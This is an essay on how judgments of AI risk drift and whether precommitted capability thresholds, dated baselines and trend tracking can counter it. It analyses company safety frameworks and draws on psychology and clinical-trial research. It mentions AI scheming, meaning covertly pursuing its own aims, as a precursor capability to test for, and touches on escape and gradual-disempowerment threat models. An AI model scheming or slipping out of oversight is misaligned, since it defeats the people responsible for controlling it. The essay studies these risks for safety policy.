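# Fixed reference points and precommitted thresholds against creeping normalization of AI risk

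## Why judgments of AI risk drift, and what a fixed reference point is

Creeping normalization is the process by which people come to accept a large change because it reaches them in small steps. The worry with AI is that companies release a more capable system every few months, users and officials get used to each one, and an ability that would have caused alarm if it had arrived all at once passes with little comment. Several proposed remedies fix a reference point in advance, such as a written threshold, a recorded prediction, a long-running measurement or an older model, and judge later systems against it. It is hard to tell whether this works, because the people who apply the old standard have also got used to the new systems.

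Judgments of AI risk drift largely because assessors usually compare a new model with the one already on sale. This comparison is sensible, since a model only slightly better than one that did no great harm will probably do no great harm either. But each new model becomes the baseline for the next, so the comparison is reassuring nearly every time, even though ten doublings in a row make a thousandfold increase.

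The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern when she studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She called it "normalization of deviance", in which an organization repeatedly breaches its own safety norms without disaster until the breach counts as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies her account to AI companies. It recounts that in the years before the accident, engineers openly documented erosion of the O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. Engineers had once had to establish that a launch was safe, but by January 1986 those who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe. When they objected to launching in the freezing weather that was forecast, managers overruled them.

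Barkett and colleagues see the same drift at the leading AI laboratories, where each generation of systems that causes no catastrophe widens the implicit safety baseline for the next. They call the inference from past success to present safety logically invalid. That is a little too strong, since a long run of quiet releases is some evidence about systems of that kind. It is much poorer evidence about a more capable system, which may differ from its predecessors in the respect that matters, as the *Challenger* launch differed from earlier ones in its cold weather. Their argument about AI also rests on analogy. They chose three disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, and they grant that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

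AI is in a worse position than NASA was, because NASA had mature procedures to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues point out that a young technology has no such standard, so whatever the industry currently does becomes the baseline. A fixed reference point is an attempt to supply that standard. It is a dated level, record or model against which people judge later systems, and it stays the same while their sense of what is normal changes.

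### Whether slow progress is the more dangerous kind

AI researchers call the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it "takeoff," and they have argued for years over whether it will be fast or slow. The comparison problem above gives a reason to doubt the intuition that a slow takeoff would be better. People would at least notice a sudden jump. Slow progress offers no natural occasion to object, because at any given date the objector has to explain why this model, barely better than the last, should be the reason to stop.

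Meanwhile people come to rely on the systems. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this line of thought from Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), in which humanity goes out "with a whimper", to a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and coauthors. In Kulveit's version, people hand over more and more functions to AI, and human influence erodes with each handover. The incentives that drove the early handovers make later ones hard to resist or undo, and there is no single moment when stopping is the obvious choice.

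The reply is that slow progress gives people more time to learn. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that if systems improve gradually, people can observe and experiment with the precursors of a dangerous system before any system can cause an existential catastrophe. It also argues that the smaller the gap between a model known to be safe and the next one, the less likely the next one is to be suddenly disastrous, though the post adds that a sudden disaster would still be possible.

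The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI has its effects only when people turn new methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that each stage can happen only so fast. If so, institutions have longer to adjust than the pace of model releases suggests, and the drift described here matters less.

The extra time that slow AI progress provides helps only if people use it, and studying weaker systems teaches the right lessons only if their dangers resemble those of far more capable ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the best-known debate on the subject, bears on whether people will use the time. In its account, if takeoff is fast, a single developer has complete control of the process and may handle it well without lobbying governments. If takeoff is slow, the work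 shifts to steering government and corporate policy through a long series of new technologies. Slow progress therefore relies mostly on collective judgments, which small steps are most likely to dull.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two debaters, also objects that progress may look smooth only in hindsight, to someone who knows which quantity to plot. People living through it may notice little before a sudden shock. That would weaken the idea that people learn from gradual progress as it happens, and it is also a reason to pick the quantity early and keep plotting it.

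Both sides can be right, since slow progress plausibly produces more evidence while making people worse at reacting to it. Fixed reference points appeal to people who hold this view because, in principle, such points correct how people react without losing the evidence.

### Baseline, criterion and response

"Drift" covers three separate changes, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

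The baseline is what a judgment treats as normal. Early writing on AI risk dealt at length with whether people could keep a very capable system isolated ("boxing") or whether it would talk or hack its way onto the internet. Then companies built useful general-purpose systems and connected them to the internet themselves, for profit. The forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes this as a change its author did not foresee, in which release became the default and air-gapping a new model came to look exotic. A commenter replied that he and a coauthor had argued in a 2015 paper (Sotala and Yampolskiy) that owners would have strong incentives to let such systems out. That forecast was in print for years, and the norm changed anyway. The forecast committed nobody to anything, but the episode is a first hint that writing something down may change little by itself.

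The criterion for what counts as dangerous can drift even when its wording stays the same. Anthropic once set one of its danger levels at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One evaluator might take "significantly" to mean giving better answers than a search engine. Two years later, when such answers are everywhere, a colleague might take it to mean getting untrained people through real laboratory work, which is a higher bar. The definition is loose enough to allow both readings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes it, scores the company's thresholds at 25 percent for how quantitative they are.

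The response to a danger can weaken even while people still recognize the danger. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a series of forum notes by an AI safety researcher, gives a possible example. Anthropic loosened its requirement to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against theft by its own employees. The company reasoned that theft contributes little to the risks its thresholds addressed, which were amateurs getting help with weapons and AI doing the work of a junior researcher. Greenblatt disagrees, partly because other actors may steal a valuable model for their own reasons. Whoever is right, the capability thresholds could stay the same while the protection attached to them shrank.

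These shifts are not necessarily mistakes. Some fears do turn out to be exaggerated, and a company that finds a safeguard useless ought to drop it. But drift is hard to deal with because, to people inside an organization, becoming careless about a risk can feel the same as learning that it is smaller than they thought.

### The missing fire alarm

The *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, included an extract from Yudkowsky's new essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

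Yudkowsky began from an experiment, published in 1968, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students sitting alone reacted 75 percent of the time. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10 percent, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. On Yudkowsky's reading, each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others looked worried, so everyone saw calm faces. He observed that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. But an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it (this is called common knowledge).

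He claimed that AGI will have no equivalent. In his view, there may be many warning signs, but they will always be arguable, and no event short of AGI itself will make it common knowledge that the time to act has come. Part of the reason is that every achievement is evidence about the task as well as about AI. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about the progress of machines, but also that chess was easier to mechanize than they had supposed, so the criterion, in the terms used above, moved just as a system met it.

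Yudkowsky's prediction has held up only in part. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 jolted many people who had paid no attention to AI, and made it much easier to advance policies to address its risks. For that reason, *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* judges Yudkowsky wrong in at least one key respect, though it grants that experts still dispute whether to take short timelines seriously.

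The analogy has weaknesses too. Real fire alarms often fail to get people to leave. In one filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people seated among actors stayed put. Societies have also taken strong precautions over the ozone hole and recombinant DNA without any single moment when worry became respectable. It seems more likely that alarms help by degrees. A parent with a thermometer reading can keep a child home more easily than a parent with a hunch, even if everyone knows the thermometer is cheap.

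That weaker version is enough to explain why agreed signals appeal to people who worry about AI. If nature will not provide an alarm, perhaps people can build one, by settling beforehand what observation will count and what will follow from it. An engineer who wants to delay a release could then point to a sentence her employer published two years earlier, and would not have to stake her reputation on her own sense of smell. (Others pin their hopes on a warning shot, a harmful event that jolts governments into acting, though it would have to come early enough and people would have to blame AI for it.)

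Developers can set their own thresholds and still be unsure whether a model has crossed one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold. Such statements warn of a possible crossing without confirming it.

### Four remedies and their vocabulary

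Four kinds of remedy recur in the literature.

- Developers or governments can set thresholds and red lines before the capability in question exists.
- Individuals and institutions can record predictions, along with alarm conditions, meaning observations that they declare in advance would change their view or their actions.
- Researchers can maintain trend trackers, which measure progress on one scale over many years.
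- Evaluators can compare each new model with a much older one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

Trend trackers and older models mainly keep the baseline fixed. Thresholds and alarm conditions are supposed to keep the criterion fixed, and the response too if they specify one.

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic defines it as a "prespecified level of AI capability" and says that reaching it signals more risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. A red line is a capability or use that people declare unacceptable and prohibit. The "tripwire capabilities" in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) fall between the two because a project that crosses one must halt development or deployment but may resume once effective protections are in place, which a red line does not allow.

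An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with an action: "if a model can do X, we will do Y first". These commitments are a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies now publish, though not every framework includes them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a 2025 count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that nine of twelve published policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

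Precommitment means binding a later decision in advance to reduce the effect of later pressure on it. It is the most demanding of these terms, and it is doubtful that many company policies qualify. A saver who puts money into an account that the bank will not open for five years has precommitted, while one who writes "do not touch" on an envelope has only made a resolution. Barkett and colleagues note that the companies whose releases these policies should constrain also define, conduct and enforce them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* states that even perfectly specified commitments would probably give way to the competitive pressure to build more capable models.

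There is a serious argument that writing something down beforehand does not constrain the people who later read it. Barkett and colleagues argue that normalization works through rule-following, so an organization can complete every safety process it has and still drift, and adding another rule is unlikely to be enough. But outsiders can at least check a dated text, and a company cannot rewrite a published threshold without leaving a trace, as it could if it changed its mind in private. The most relevant cases are those in which a developer reached a line it had drawn earlier and keeping to it would have required a sacrifice, such as delaying a release or losing a lead over a competitor.

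## The parts of a threshold written in advance

To judge whether a company kept to a line, an outsider has to know exactly what the line was. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, the usual design dates from late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks and METR published an introduction to the idea. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, then gave the design a general form in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The September paper dealt with if-then commitments, and the December paper sketched "tripwire capabilities" that could trigger them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that company policies built this way use capability as a stand-in for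 risk.

A threshold written in advance has eight parts, and each can change while the others stay the same. The table below uses the High threshold for biology from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) as an example.

| Part | What it does | In the High biology threshold | How someone could reinterpret it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Identifies who causes the harm, and how | Terrorists and other non-state actors attack more often, using known agents | Decide that lack of knowledge never held such people back |
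| Indicator | Turns the ability into something testable | Automated tests with preset scores, plus deeper expert studies | Replace the tests, or discount a high score as unlike real use |
| Line | Sets how much ability is too much | "Meaningful" help that enables novices to create known threats | Ask for more before help counts as "meaningful" |
| Baseline clause | Fixes what the help is compared with | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Compare with today's tools |
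| Evidence standard | Sets how sure the company must be | "Holistic judgment" of all the evidence | Ask for proof of a crossing where doubt used to be enough |
| Deciding body | Settles who makes the call | An internal group recommends, and the chief executive or a delegate decides | Appoint people who weigh the evidence differently |
| Response | Fixes what follows | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Accept weaker safeguards as sufficient |
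| Revision rule | Governs changes to the text | Internal review at least once a year | Rewrite any of the other parts |

Outsiders can easily see when a company rewrites a published line. It is much harder for them to see when the company quietly asks for stronger evidence or swaps a hard test for an easier one, because the published text stays the same. OpenAI says it sets the test scores beforehand, but its framework does not list them.

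### OpenAI's High and Critical lines

In version 2, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical covers abilities that could open a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

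| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering cycle of a threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks on such targets from a broad goal |
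| Self-improvement | Does as much for OpenAI's researchers as giving each one a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their 2024 baseline | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generational model improvement in one fifth of the wall-clock time of equivalent 2024 progress, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model's weights, and for biology and cybersecurity it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document better supports a strict reading, in which the safeguards must be in place before development resumes, because elsewhere it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. On a lenient reading, OpenAI could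 end the halt by writing the standard down.

OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. So in April 2025 it had defined the Critical threshold but left most of the response to write later, quite possibly with a particular model in mind.

### A baseline with a date on it

Two of the three High lines compare the model with a stated year, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose 4 in 100 novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 12 in 100 can with the AI models already on sale, and 15 in 100 can with a new model. The new model multiplies the success rate by 3.75 compared with 2021, but by only 1.25 compared with the models already on sale. If the company had set the line at a doubling, the new model would be far over it on the first comparison and well under it on the second. After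 six more models with the same gain over their predecessor, 57 in 100 novices would succeed, though none of the six would have come near doubling the rate of the model before it.

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no date. A model crosses it by removing "existing" bottlenecks, which could mean those of April 2025 or those that remain when someone reads the definition. On the second reading, each model that removes a bottleneck leaves fewer for the next model to remove, so the threshold gets harder to cross as models improve. Including a date would have easily ruled out the second reading.

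The same problem arises with rates of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that a baseline trend must come from a fixed period, because a rolling trend steepens as progress speeds up and may never show a break. If progress sped up by half every year, each year would look only 1.5 times as fast as the one before, but within four years the pace would be more than five times the original. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement avoids this because its baseline is fixed at 2024.

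One drawback of dated baselines is that past conditions become hard to reconstruct. In a 2024 RAND exercise, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites, one group planned attacks with a language model and the other with only the internet, and the viability of their plans did not differ significantly. A group limited to the internet today would still find AI-written answers at the top of its search results. An evaluator who wanted a true 2021 comparison would have to rebuild the tools of 2021 or rely on old results. What OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 may be even harder to establish unless somebody measured it then. The one-fifth figure is easier to check, since OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example and suggests four weeks as the accelerated pace, which implies that the original step took about twenty weeks. Even so, someone would have to decide whether a later improvement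 was equally large.

The more serious objection is that a model can cross a dated threshold by giving help that anyone can already get elsewhere, so holding it back protects few people. The Frontier Model Forum presents this as an unresolved choice. A fixed historical standard gives a clear benchmark but could handicap a careful developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, while judging only the risk that each model adds can let the total rise gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Version 2 combines the two approaches. It measures the help a model gives novices against a 2021 baseline, but it also lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards, under stated conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. The dated baseline therefore helps keep the test for crossing the threshold from shifting, but does much less to keep the safeguards from weakening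 afterwards.

### Tests that run out before the line

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and calls for a "deep dive", such as expert probing or a laboratory study, when it wants more evidence. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it.

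The automated tests tend to saturate, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them, long before anyone can say that a model has crossed the threshold. The threshold concerns what people could do in the world, while the tests cover the part that is easiest to put into questions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides a biological attack into stages and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. In a simplified version, again with invented numbers, an attacker has a 30 percent chance of making a good plan, a 10 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10 percent chance of releasing the result effectively, or 0.3 percent overall. A model that makes planning certain raises this to 1 percent. That model would get a perfect score on a test of planning, so the test could not register further improvement, and the remaining danger would depend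 entirely on the other two stages.

Something like this has happened with real tests. The written questions about biological threats that OpenAI uses are saturated. On a harder test of practical virology, the best models score about 52 percent, against about 22 percent for experts, so that test can still measure some improvement. But neither test covers the whole chain from idea to attack. The bottleneck offers only limited reassurance because, according to the paper, laboratory automation is wearing down the practical barriers and an attacker who fails on one route may have another.

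A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, since a model that cannot help with the plan is unlikely to help with the rest. Quick tests are therefore enough while models do badly. A high score is poor evidence that a model is above the threshold, so once models do well, evaluators can say only that they cannot rule out a crossing. The decision then depends on the company's rule for uncertain cases. A company that requires proof of a crossing before it adds safeguards can release the model while slower studies continue, whereas one that must rule out a crossing has to add the safeguards before release.

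Version 2 does not specify which of these applies. The internal group can find that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for more research. OpenAI has been cautious at the High level. It said in 2025 that it did not have "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High biology threshold, but treated the model as High anyway. Anthropic made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, after a trial in which access to the model multiplied people's scores on a planning task by 1.82. Even realistic studies may settle little, however. In Anthropic's next trials, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, just under a preset signal of 2, and evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences could all be noise.

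A developer gives up fairly little by being cautious when the response is to add safeguards and it can still sell the model. At Critical, the response is to stop development, so applying the "cannot rule out" standard means giving up much more, and pressure to require firmer proof is likely at that level. Repeated precaution also makes the label less informative. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are both High, for example, although the newer model does clearly better on the virology test.

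Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes that companies replace broad capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. His main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. The skills are causally linked, so the list runs from basic abilities towards catastrophic ones and gives companies "penultimate redlines" to stop at. Standards bodies would agree on a common list, perhaps after a first draft by the Frontier Model Forum. Pistillo thinks narrow skills are easier to test for and agree on, and easier for outsiders to check, than a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance".

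He also notes the objections that researchers understand capabilities poorly, that new ones appear quickly, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. In response, he proposes starting with the skills experts already agree on. Another difficulty is that the absence of a necessary skill rules out the dangerous ability, but its presence proves little. As models improve, they will probably acquire every skill on the list, and evaluators will again be unable to rule the danger out. Evaluators using the list would also miss a model that reached the same ability by an unlisted route. Precursors look most useful for giving early warning.

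### Who decides and who may rewrite

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders whom OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, without the group if necessary. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people who apply a threshold can also redefine it. In version 2, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a less demanding category. It gave reasons for both changes and published a change log, so others can at least challenge them.

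Few experts would let companies set thresholds alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from an OECD network of AI policy experts and the rest AI researchers. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They disagreed most with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (average −1.43), and on average they also disagreed that governments alone should set them (−0.42). They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

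Respondents favoured three of the four main types of threshold about equally: capability thresholds (averaging 1.13), risk thresholds (1.07), which state a probability and severity of harm, and red lines (1.01). Thresholds on the computing power used in training averaged only 0.28, and respondents widely agreed (1.20) that these should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

Views on the response varied more. Respondents gave a score of 1.27 to pausing development and deployment when a system crosses a red line, and 0.83 to pausing at a capability threshold when adequate safeguards are unavailable. They were exactly neutral on a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they thought current risk estimates were too unreliable. Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than others of companies notifying an independent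 public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

The survey records what one community of experts thought before version 2 existed. It did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are. Respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which the survey intended to mean that companies or regulators should update them frequently, not that they should stay fixed. The researchers concede that the term was confusing. If respondents took it as intended, they wanted thresholds that outsiders can check and that also change often. A threshold that changes often is a poor reference point unless someone keeps the old versions and compares them.

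### One line for several companies

Because each company writes its own thresholds, two companies can respond differently to the same ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, compares the wording used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies are closest on biology, where all three have a lower threshold about helping people of modest skill or means. They differ widely on cybersecurity. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, Google DeepMind's describes an outcome ("additional expected harm at severe scale"), and Anthropic has had none since February 2026, when it dropped the category without ever having settled on a threshold for it.

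This made a practical difference in April 2026. Evaluators test what models can do unaided with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's model did better on this test, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so any precautions it took were voluntary.

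For misuse, the paper starts by estimating the expected harm that AI adds. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts each year by the chance of success and the damage per success, both with and without AI. It adds up the differences across all types of attack, then scales the total by how openly the company releases the model. By this method, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year, compared with a reference figure of $1 billion from California's AI law. The paper admits that its figures are shaky. They start from an estimate of yearly cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, rely on uncited guesses about the effect of restricted access, and leave out AI's help to defenders.

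The paper's proposed threshold does not depend on that calculation. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if, with a fixed computing budget and a preset number of trials, its rate of completing the simulated attack were distinguishable from zero. The paper applies this rule to the lower end of a confidence interval so that one lucky run cannot trigger the safeguards. This does not work, because the lower end of the interval it specifies (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero after a single success. One completion in ten trials gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has about an 18 percent chance of crossing it in 10 trials and an 87 percent chance in 100.

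The paper does not yet propose a working threshold for biology, because no existing test is at once unsaturated, validated across companies, and broad enough to cover every step of an attack.

For AI that speeds up AI research, it proposes a threshold of progress at five times the trend rate for at least three months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace over a year, and OpenAI's is a fivefold pace over "several months". If "several" means three, the two companies' thresholds match, because each amounts to twelve extra months of progress. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

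The paper applies the rule to Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models were gaining about 16 points a year in 2024, and they gained at a rate of about 44 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is 2.7 times the old pace, well short of the rule's threshold of five. But this calculation measures how fast the company's models improved before Mythos Preview was available to help with research, so any acceleration the model causes will show up only in its successors.

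## What other fields show about criteria fixed in advance

AI companies have published thresholds only since late 2023, so there is little record of how such commitments hold up over time. Other fields have fixed criteria in advance for much longer. Psychologists have tested the practice in experiments, and clinical trials must follow it. Central banks and NASA have both reached written thresholds when acting on them would have had serious drawbacks.

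### Choosing the criterion before seeing the candidate

The cleanest evidence that it helps to fix criteria in advance comes from research on hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess an applicant for the job of police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and was either streetwise with little formal education or the reverse. Participants saw the same strengths in the men and the women, but changed their idea of the job, giving more weight to education when an educated man was applying. In the last experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to say how much each criterion mattered before they learned the applicant's sex.

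People who adjust a criterion this way can sincerely believe that they picked the best-qualified person. A company that sees a new model's scores before deciding what counts as "meaningful" help to novices is in much the same position as the participants who saw the applicant first. The remedy carries over only in part. The experimenters could hide the applicant's sex, but a company always knows that the model under test is its own, though it could have graders score unlabeled answers from several models. Participants also made their decisions only minutes after committing to a criterion, and they had no money at stake. Nor does the experiment show what people do when they dislike the result of a criterion they chose and are free to choose again.

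### Standards that drift without a motive

The hiring study involved a preference, even if participants were unaware of it, but standards can also drift among people who have nothing at stake. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For about half of the students, the share of dots from the blue end fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix did not change their judgments.

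The effect also appeared in judgments closer to risk. In an experiment with 48 students, those for whom threatening faces became rare began to see threats in faces that they had earlier passed as harmless. Another 84 students played members of a research ethics board, and those who saw unethical proposals become rare rejected more of the ambiguous ones. (In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would hand people a plant that causes itching and tell them that it cures it.)

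Levari and colleagues told one group that blue dots would become less common, but the group's judgments drifted anyway. In a further experiment with 91 students, they asked some to judge the same dot the same way throughout, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. Both groups still drifted. On the study's fitted coefficients, students given only the instruction ended up about a quarter further from the stable group than students given no instruction, and those also offered the prize ended up about 30 percent closer. A small chance of $10 is a weak incentive, and Levari and colleagues tested warnings and prizes only on dots, so professionals judging real threats might do better.

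The main result is hard to apply to AI because it runs in the opposite direction. When threats became rare, people's idea of a threat widened. In creeping normalization, impressive abilities become common and people's idea of an alarming ability narrows. Only one of the seven experiments tested that direction. It had 22 students, and those who saw the share of blue dots rise from 6 percent to 50 percent stopped calling some dots blue that they had called blue before. This fits the worry about AI, but a single experiment that small is weak evidence. Catastrophes caused by AI remain rare, so people who attend to harms more than to abilities might come to treat smaller and smaller incidents as serious. Both shifts could happen at once in different groups.

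In another experiment, Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots gradually for some students and all at once for others, and the two groups' judgments drifted by about the same amount. The drift depended on the mix people had got used to, and how slowly the mix had changed made no detectable difference. If judgments of AI work the same way, a sudden jump in ability would cause more alarm at first but would not stop people from adapting to it.

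Later work mostly confirms the effect but finds that it depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and, in one condition, told participants whether each answer was right. Participants without this feedback reproduced the 2018 result, but those who received it drifted the other way and became less likely to call a given dot blue once blue was rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they say "yes" and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious about saying "yes". Visual search studies had already found the second pattern. In one simulated baggage check, people missed a far larger share of guns and knives when 2 percent of bags contained them than when half did.

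*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 results from visual search, found that feedback makes the shift in people's criterion larger. This is a problem for people who assess AI models, because the feedback they get is lopsided. Someone will probably tell them if they hold back a harmless model, perhaps after a rival releases a similar one, but they may never find out if they approve a model that helps an attacker two years later.

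Psychologists still disagree about the cause and reach of the 2018 effect. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two successful replications with colors and finds that a 1965 theory predicts the size of the shift. According to this range-frequency theory, people judge an item partly by its position in the range of items they have seen and partly by how many of those items rank below it. Levari seems to have adopted a similar explanation, since PhilArchive lists a 2022 paper of his with a title saying that range-frequency effects can "explain and eliminate" the phenomenon. Others doubt that the effect is universal. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger) notes that older adults in particular may not show it, and *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites findings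 that social context shapes it. If the range-frequency explanation is right, people should drift less when the old examples stay in the set they judge by, which would support using a fixed reference point.

### Registered outcomes in medicine

Committing to criteria in advance helped in hiring, and medical researchers have tried it in clinical trials. A trial usually measures many things, and investigators who wait for the results before deciding which measure matters will often find one that looks good by luck. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5 percent standard of significance, a useless drug has a 64 percent chance of appearing to work on at least one. Since about 2000, investigators have increasingly had to name a primary outcome, the measure that determines whether the trial succeeds, in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov.

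Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If investigators had still been free to choose their measure after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 (56 percent) could have reported a success, almost exactly the old rate.

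The result is striking, but Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot establish that registration caused it. Investigators registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the comparison cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage. Kaplan and Irvin did check whether later trials used tougher comparisons, and found that the share using a placebo was about the same (60 percent before, 64 percent after).

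The study recorded whether trials were registered before publication, which is different from registering them before they started. In its table, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Those investigators may have fixed their outcomes in private protocols at the start, but they could not have entered them in that registry until the trials were under way.

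Registration worked much less well where nobody with power over the researchers compared the results with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015 and compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or registry. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87 percent). The trial researchers had correctly reported 76 percent of the promised primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. The 87 percent figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a single missing minor outcome was enough for a trial to count, but 13 trials left out at least one promised primary outcome altogether.

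These articles broke a lenient rule in CONSORT, a guideline on reporting trials that all five journals were listed as endorsing. The rule allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they report the change and give a reason, which would have taken a few sentences.

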